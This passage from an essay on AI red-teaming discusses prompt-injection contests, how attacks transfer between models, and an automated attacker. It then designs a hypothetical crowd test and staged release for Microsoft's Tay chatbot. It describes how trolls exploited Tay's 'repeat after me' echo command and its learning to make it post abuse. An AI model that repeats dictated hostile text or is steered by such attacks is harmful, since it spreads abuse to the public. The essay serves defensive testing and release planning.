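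One answer is to give every model the same test. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 sets of tests, drawing partly on what its contestants had found. The company pays for these evaluations itself, but it also does private testing for AI developers, and it has published a policy on conflicts of interest. The results should be easier to compare than those of contests, but fixed tests lose some of what makes a contest useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to particular defences. It values competitions because participants can do the same. A developer probably needs both, because a good score on the fixed test doesn't show that a crowd would fail to break the model.

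### What the results predict

Attacks found in a contest can also work on some models that weren't in it. For example, attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 event worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In the replay after the follow-up, 16 per cent of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which also wasn't in the contest, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can therefore expect some old attacks to work on a new model, though perhaps less often.

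Attacks that beat well-defended models were the most likely to work on other models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A company that learns of an attack on a competitor's strong model should take it as a serious warning about its own model, but it can infer much less from an attack on a weak one.

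The order of the models also stayed much the same throughout the follow-up, so a contest can give a reasonable idea of which model is harder to attack under its rules. But it is a poor guide to how many failures remain. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks when the contest ended. Some successes were near copies, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates, but people would probably have found more successful attacks in a fourth week.

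An experiment by OpenAI suggests that human contestants had missed a lot. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained an AI model to attack other models and tested it on a copy of the follow-up contest. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while human contestants had succeeded in only a small share. The comparison somewhat favours the AI attacker, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest for its last wave and received fewer human attempts than the other models, and the result is OpenAI's own. But so large a gap is hard to explain by these caveats alone, so a low success rate among human contestants may reflect their limits as much as the model's strength.

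Dziemian and colleagues warn that their success rates do not measure security in real use. They describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. OpenAI's result shows that a more skilful attacker can still do better. Tay's users had another advantage because they could keep talking to the bot and change their approach after each reply.

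No published study appears to have counted how many of the failures a recruited crowd found in a model before release were also found by the public afterwards. Anthropic's two rounds come closest, but they covered only one defence and a handful of questions. A better comparison should be possible, because several of the 22 models in Gray Swan's 2025 contest had not yet been released, and their developers presumably have records of how people later misused them.

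## What would a test of Tay against a hostile crowd have needed?

Microsoft could have tested Tay against a hostile crowd in March 2016 with the technology available at the time. The test would have needed about 150 people, a private copy of the bot and roughly three weeks. Microsoft and NIST have since published methods that cover parts of such a test, but Microsoft set up its AI red team only in 2018, so Tay's engineers didn't have these guides. The ideas of rewarding testers for copying one another and giving them an audience, along with all the numbers in the schedule, are proposals for this case and aren't based on established practice.

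### A description of the attackers

The engineers would first have had to decide whom they were defending against. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends writing a *threat profile* describing who might misuse a system, what they would try to do, how they would do it and what harm would follow. It also recommends considering how many attackers there may be and what motivates them. The draft concerns very large AI models that could threaten public safety, so it applies to Tay only by analogy.

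A test of Tay would have needed a description of the likely attackers, and half a page would have been enough. It would have described a few hundred people, most of them anonymous and without technical skill, who wanted a screenshot of a Microsoft product praising Hitler and had all day to get one. When something worked, they would post it on a message board within minutes and others would copy it. "A few hundred" is a guess, but anyone who remembered the Coca-Cola campaign and spent an afternoon reading /pol/ could have known the rest.

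*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. For Tay, the obvious harm was a verified account posting racial abuse. A user might dictate the words, Tay might compose them, or Tay might repeat words it had picked up from somebody else. Writing down these possibilities would have taken five people a day. The list wouldn't have caught any fault by itself, but it would have shown the engineers that they needed to check whether a stranger could make Tay post the stranger's own words.

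### The built-in commands

Testers could have looked for exploitable commands without a crowd. If the echo command was a written rule, as Thomas argued, two engineers could have searched Tay's rules for any that insert the user's words into a reply, and tried each one with a slur. For the remaining commands, they could have checked what happens when the sender is another bot, and how the reply looks to a stranger who hasn't seen the rest of the conversation.

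If the designers had wanted to keep the echo as a game, they could have sent the echoed text through the filter on outgoing posts. The later testers could then have tried to get past that filter.

This review would very probably have caught the echo command, which produced most of Tay's worst tweets. It should also have raised doubts about letting strangers send photos for the bot to caption. It might have caught the loop in which Tay answered its own posts. It would have missed the remark about Ricky Gervais, which no single rule produced.

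This part of the test takes each engineer 20 hours, and no other part offers as much for the money. Microsoft's red team later had a similar success with an AI product that processed videos. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an outdated piece of ordinary video software let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by sending a specially made file. If Thomas was right about where Tay's rules came from, Tay had also inherited a weakness from an old component.

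### The testers

Microsoft would then have needed about ten specialists: people who moderate or study trolling boards, people who make Twitter bots, and people who remember older chatbots. The last group is easy to overlook. A few days after Tay's shutdown, a reader of the blog Exploring Possibility Space commented that the scripted chatbots of the late 1990s had the same feature, and that users could make them flood a chatroom with their own source code. That comment led Thomas to the ALICE rules for repeating a user's words.

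Such people weren't hard to find in 2016. Sinders followed the work of bot-makers such as Allison Parrish, so one invitation could have led to several others.

Each specialist would work alone for six hours. They would probably have found that Tay insulted Zoe Quinn even when nobody typed "Gamergate", that it answered a question about the Holocaust with "It was made up", and that it wrote to people who hadn't asked to hear from it. The work comes to only 60 hours, but specialists are scarce, and Microsoft calls expert red-teamers "a limited resource" even now.

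The crowd itself can be less expert, since most people on /pol/ weren't experts either. Sixty students and hobbyists who enjoy breaking things would be enough. Microsoft wouldn't have needed to hire committed racists, which would have caused a scandal if it became known. Testers would have to read and write abuse, so they should be free to stop without losing their pay. Microsoft's red team now has procedures that let members disengage, and it offers them mental health support.

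### A board, a private copy and an audience

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* suggests that testers record their findings in a shared spreadsheet, so that they can get ideas from one another's examples and avoid duplicating work. This is the closest equivalent in Microsoft's guidance to the message board a hostile crowd would use.

People on /pol/ got ideas from one another and freely copied each other's attempts, which is how one person's find became thousands of tweets. The test therefore needs a board where testers can post pictures and instructions and reply to each other while the bot is running. Testers would earn points for finding a new failure, and also whenever somebody else copied or improved their method. They would vote for the worst screenshot of the hour. These rewards only crudely imitate what people got out of /pol/,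 but paying everyone a flat fee would imitate it even less well.

Microsoft's guide recommends testing, as far as possible, through the interface that customers will use. For Tay that interface was Twitter, where a public test would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. The engineers would have needed a closed copy with the same public timeline, photos, replies and private messages, but no connection to the real account. If Tay's accidental return on 30 March had happened on such a copy, Twitter users would not have seen its tweets. Know Your Meme reports that Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes that morning. That is 280 a minute, nearly three times its average rate on launch day.

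The copy also needs observers. Ten staff members would read every reply as a stranger would and count it as a failure if Microsoft would have to delete it, even if a user had dictated the words. Contests that don't count dictated text make the mistake of leaving out these failures.

The person with authority to stop the bot should also be on duty during the test, without knowing when the testers will find something. NIST suggests drills for urgent cases of misuse, and this test would serve as one. When Tay was live, instructions for using the echo command were public five minutes after somebody discovered it. If Microsoft's staff had taken an hour to notice the command being misused in a test, the company would have learned something important about its launch plans, whatever it then did about the command.

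### Why six hours would be too short

NIST recommends comparing the time a red team has with the time available to real attackers. Six hours would not have been the right length for a test of Tay, even though its attackers found the echo command 5 hours and 50 minutes after their first thread began.

Suppose a test crowd is equally likely to find the command at any moment, and takes 5.83 hours on average. The chance that it still hasn't found the command after *t* hours is

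e^(−t/5.83)

This gives a six-hour test, as long as the real search, a 36 per cent chance of missing the command. The chance falls to 13 per cent after 12 hours and about 2 per cent after 24.

A single observed wait for someone to find the command is weak evidence of the average wait. The real crowd also had help from the rest of Twitter, and the person who stumbled on the command may not have been trying to provoke Tay. Sixty testers who each send a message a minute would produce 60 exchanges a minute, compared with Tay's average of about 100, so they would need ten hours to match the real search's total of about 36,000. All of their messages would be hostile, though, so they might need fewer exchanges. Twelve hours, spread over two days, seems a reasonable minimum for one round.

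The testers would have needed to continue after their first successful attack, so that Microsoft could see how fast the method spread, what people did with it, and what they tried next once the engineers had blocked it.

### Learning switched on

If Tay was going to learn from the public, it would have needed to learn from the testers too. The engineers would have saved a version before the test and another each evening. After the test, they would have put the same 200 harmless questions to every saved version and compared the answers.

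A short session could easily miss this kind of damage. Thomas quotes a developer, "bitshepard", whose chatbot became casually racist a day or two after he switched it on. He found from the logs that one abusive person was responsible. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it still occasionally said something racist. This is one anecdote from an internet forum, but it suggests that engineers should run the test for more than one day and log who typed what.

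They could get more from those logs by feeding the crowd's messages to a second copy with learning switched off. At 100 messages a minute, replaying one round would take a little over seven hours. If only the learning copy became abusive, learning would be the likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because the testers would have been reacting to the learning copy's replies and not the second copy's.

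Nobody has shown that Tay learned any of its worst lines from users, so it is unclear which of its failures this test would have caught. Microsoft would have found out before the launch with about 20 hours of engineers' time.

### A schedule

The table is based on a rate of one exchange a minute for each tester, and slightly less for the engineers reviewing commands. The two crowds are made up of different people, because testers who have already beaten the bot tend to repeat themselves.

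| Work | People | Hours each | Total hours | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the attackers | 5 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Review the commands | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Specialists working alone | 10 | 6 | 60 | 3,600 |
| First crowd | 60 | 12 | 720 | 43,200 |
| Second crowd, after repairs | 60 | 12 | 720 | 43,200 |
| Staff reading replies in both rounds | 10 | 24 | 240 | 0 |
| Compare saved versions | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,200 |
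| Total | | | 1,840 | 93,200 |

The description, the review and the specialists' sessions would fill the first week. The first crowd would come in the second week, leaving a few days for repairs before the second crowd arrived in the third. At an assumed $50 an hour, people's time would cost $92,000, and the private copy and the repairs would add to that. The number of exchanges would be close to the 96,000 tweets Tay sent in public, but nearly all of them would be with people trying to make it fail.

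### What a clean result would justify

If neither crowd finds a serious failure in 86,400 exchanges, then by the rule of three the failure rate should be below 0.0035 per cent, or about three bad tweets in 96,000.

Microsoft couldn't have relied on this, because the rule assumes independent exchanges and the board is designed to let testers influence one another. If one tester overlooks a method, the others are more likely to overlook it too, since they are all reading the same suggestions. Microsoft needed to know the chance that a whole crowd finds something serious, and it would have had only two observations of that. The 95 per cent upper limit on that chance after *k* clean crowds is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which for two crowds is 78 per cent. If the first crowd found faults and only the second was clean, the limit is 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

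Getting it below 5 per cent would take 59 clean crowds and more than $2 million in testers' pay. Letting testers share makes the test more realistic but its statistics much weaker, and I don't see a way round that.

A clean result would still show that the echo command and obvious variants of it were gone, and that 120 determined people sharing notes couldn't break the bot in the time they had. That would justify letting a limited number of outsiders talk to it, but not opening it to everybody on Twitter at full speed. It also wouldn't justify any claim about a version the engineers changed afterwards. NIST recommends leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer measures and the risk it accepts, partly because attackers keep learning after release.

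A private test therefore can't reproduce the public. NIST lists the difficulty of imitating attackers among the main problems in managing misuse, and adds that a realistic imitation may be unethical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) says that most tests before release take place in controlled settings that can't account for what happens in real use. But that doesn't mean a company must choose between testing a bot privately and releasing it to all of Twitter.

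### Release in stages

In a *staged release*, a company opens a system to progressively larger groups, with conditions for continuing or stopping. NIST's draft lists this method, along with returning to an earlier version when people misuse the current one. It warns that a developer can do little to take back a model that the public has downloaded, but Tay ran on Microsoft's own computers, so Microsoft could have withdrawn it or slowed it down at any time.

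The stages below assume that Tay is awake for 12 hours a day, which would suit a bot that announced its bedtime.

| Who can write to Tay | Maximum posts per minute | Days | Maximum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invited people | 12 | 2 | 17,280 |
| 10,000 people who sign up | 24 | 2 | 34,560 |
| Anyone on Twitter | 24 | 3 | 51,840 |
| Anyone on Twitter | 100 | No fixed end | No fixed limit |

If each post took five seconds to read, one or two people at a time could read everything Tay posted in its first week. That would take 144 hours and cost $7,200 at the same rate of pay. With a limit of 24 posts a minute, many users would get no answer and some would find the bot dull, which a marketing department would notice.

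The limit matters because the number of bad posts depends on how fast the bot tweets and how long it takes somebody to stop it. On launch day Tay may have had about seven hours between the publication of the instructions and its sign-off, enough for 42,000 tweets at its average rate. With a limit of 24 a minute and someone who stopped the bot within ten minutes, it would have sent at most 240. Even if half of those were vile, Microsoft would have had 120 to delete. The same limit would have cut the 4,200 tweets Tay sent during its accidental return to 360.

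Somebody has to be able to stop the bot without calling a meeting. NIST recommends deciding in advance who is responsible for responding to misuse. For Tay, Microsoft could have named one person for each shift and written down rules like these before the launch:

- Stop Tay at once if it posts a slur or praises genocide, whoever supplied the words. Restart it only when an engineer can explain how it happened.
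- Pause it if ten accounts send messages with the same unusual opening within ten minutes.
- Pause it if instructions for misusing it appear on a message board, which means that somebody must be watching the boards.
- Pause it if the readers fall more than five minutes behind, or if nobody can reach the person in charge.

A company should set these rules beforehand because it will find reasons to carry on once reporters are writing about its product. The rule about repeated openings would probably have caught the echo command soon after 16:55, when strangers began typing "repeat after me" to Tay. A program could apply the rule without waiting for a person to notice the pattern.

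Trolls could use these rules to switch Tay off whenever they liked, by finding one more way to make it swear. That would be a serious objection for a hospital's booking system, but nobody depended on Tay, and an afternoon's silence would have harmed Microsoft much less than Tay's posts did.

A worse weakness of the early stages is that a thousand invited people may include no trolls. Microsoft would then be running another user study, and might again be reassured by the results. The people on /pol/ started their thread on the day anyone could write to Tay, and would probably have ignored a trial they couldn't join. Microsoft could put some of its hostile testers among the invited users, but the bot would still first face a real hostile crowd when it opened to everyone. The limit on posts therefore stays at 24 a minute for three more days after that opening.

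A staged release does not prevent embarrassment either. But the story would have been smaller, about a bot that said something awful and stopped posting ten minutes later, and fewer people would have received abuse.

### What Microsoft and NIST recommend now

Microsoft's practice has changed a great deal since Tay. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. Microsoft reports that its red-teaming of the new Bing covered both malicious users and ordinary users who run into harmful content. Its training module *What is AI red teaming?* includes, as an example of harm, a company's social media chatbot that somebody corrupts into producing hate speech.

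The table compares the eight parts of the test with two Microsoft documents and NIST's draft on misuse.

| Part of the test | *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* | Microsoft's planning guide | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of attackers | Yes | Partly | Yes, with numbers and motives |
| Review of every command | Partly: tests whole systems | Partly: assigns testers to features | Partly: tests whole systems |
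| Specialist testers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared board | No | Shared spreadsheet | No |
| Private copy with an audience | No | Realistic interface, no audience | Realistic setting, no audience |
| Time to match the attackers' | No | Only a reminder to plan testers' time | Yes |
| Learning switched on | No | No | No, but return to earlier versions |
| Staged release and stopping | No | No | Yes, without fixed stopping rules |

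None of the three describes a test in which members of a crowd share their findings as they go. Microsoft's red team defines the attacker it imitates as a "person or persons", which could include a crowd, but each of its five published case studies has only one kind of actor: a scammer, a user in distress, an average user and, in two studies, an adversarial user. The team observes that jailbreaks written by hand circulate widely on online forums, and uses this as a reason to try simple attacks first. That would have been good advice for testing Tay.

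NIST discusses sharing as part of judging risk. It advises a developer to consider what the public may learn about getting round a safeguard, whether the developer will hear of it first, and how quickly the developer can fix the problem. It doesn't tell a red team to share its methods with the other testers and watch what they do.

Both bodies also treat testing as something a company has to repeat. Microsoft tested its Phi-3 language models in "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack, engineers make repairs and testers attack again. The aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth to the attacker. Dictating a slur to Tay took one line of typing, so almost any repair would have helped. Microsoft's planning guide adds that testers' examples don't show how common a harm is, so developers need to measure that separately and systematically.

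More of the newest official work concerns what happens after release. NIST (2026) still lists as open questions how often a company should monitor a system and how to combine automatic monitoring with human checks, so a Tay team would have had to settle both for itself. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) set out plans to update the agency's guidance on responding to incidents. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the new version may have a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and that workshop participants warned that automated attacks and failures may move faster than people can respond. A week later, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents, which is meant to support practice guides it has not yet written.
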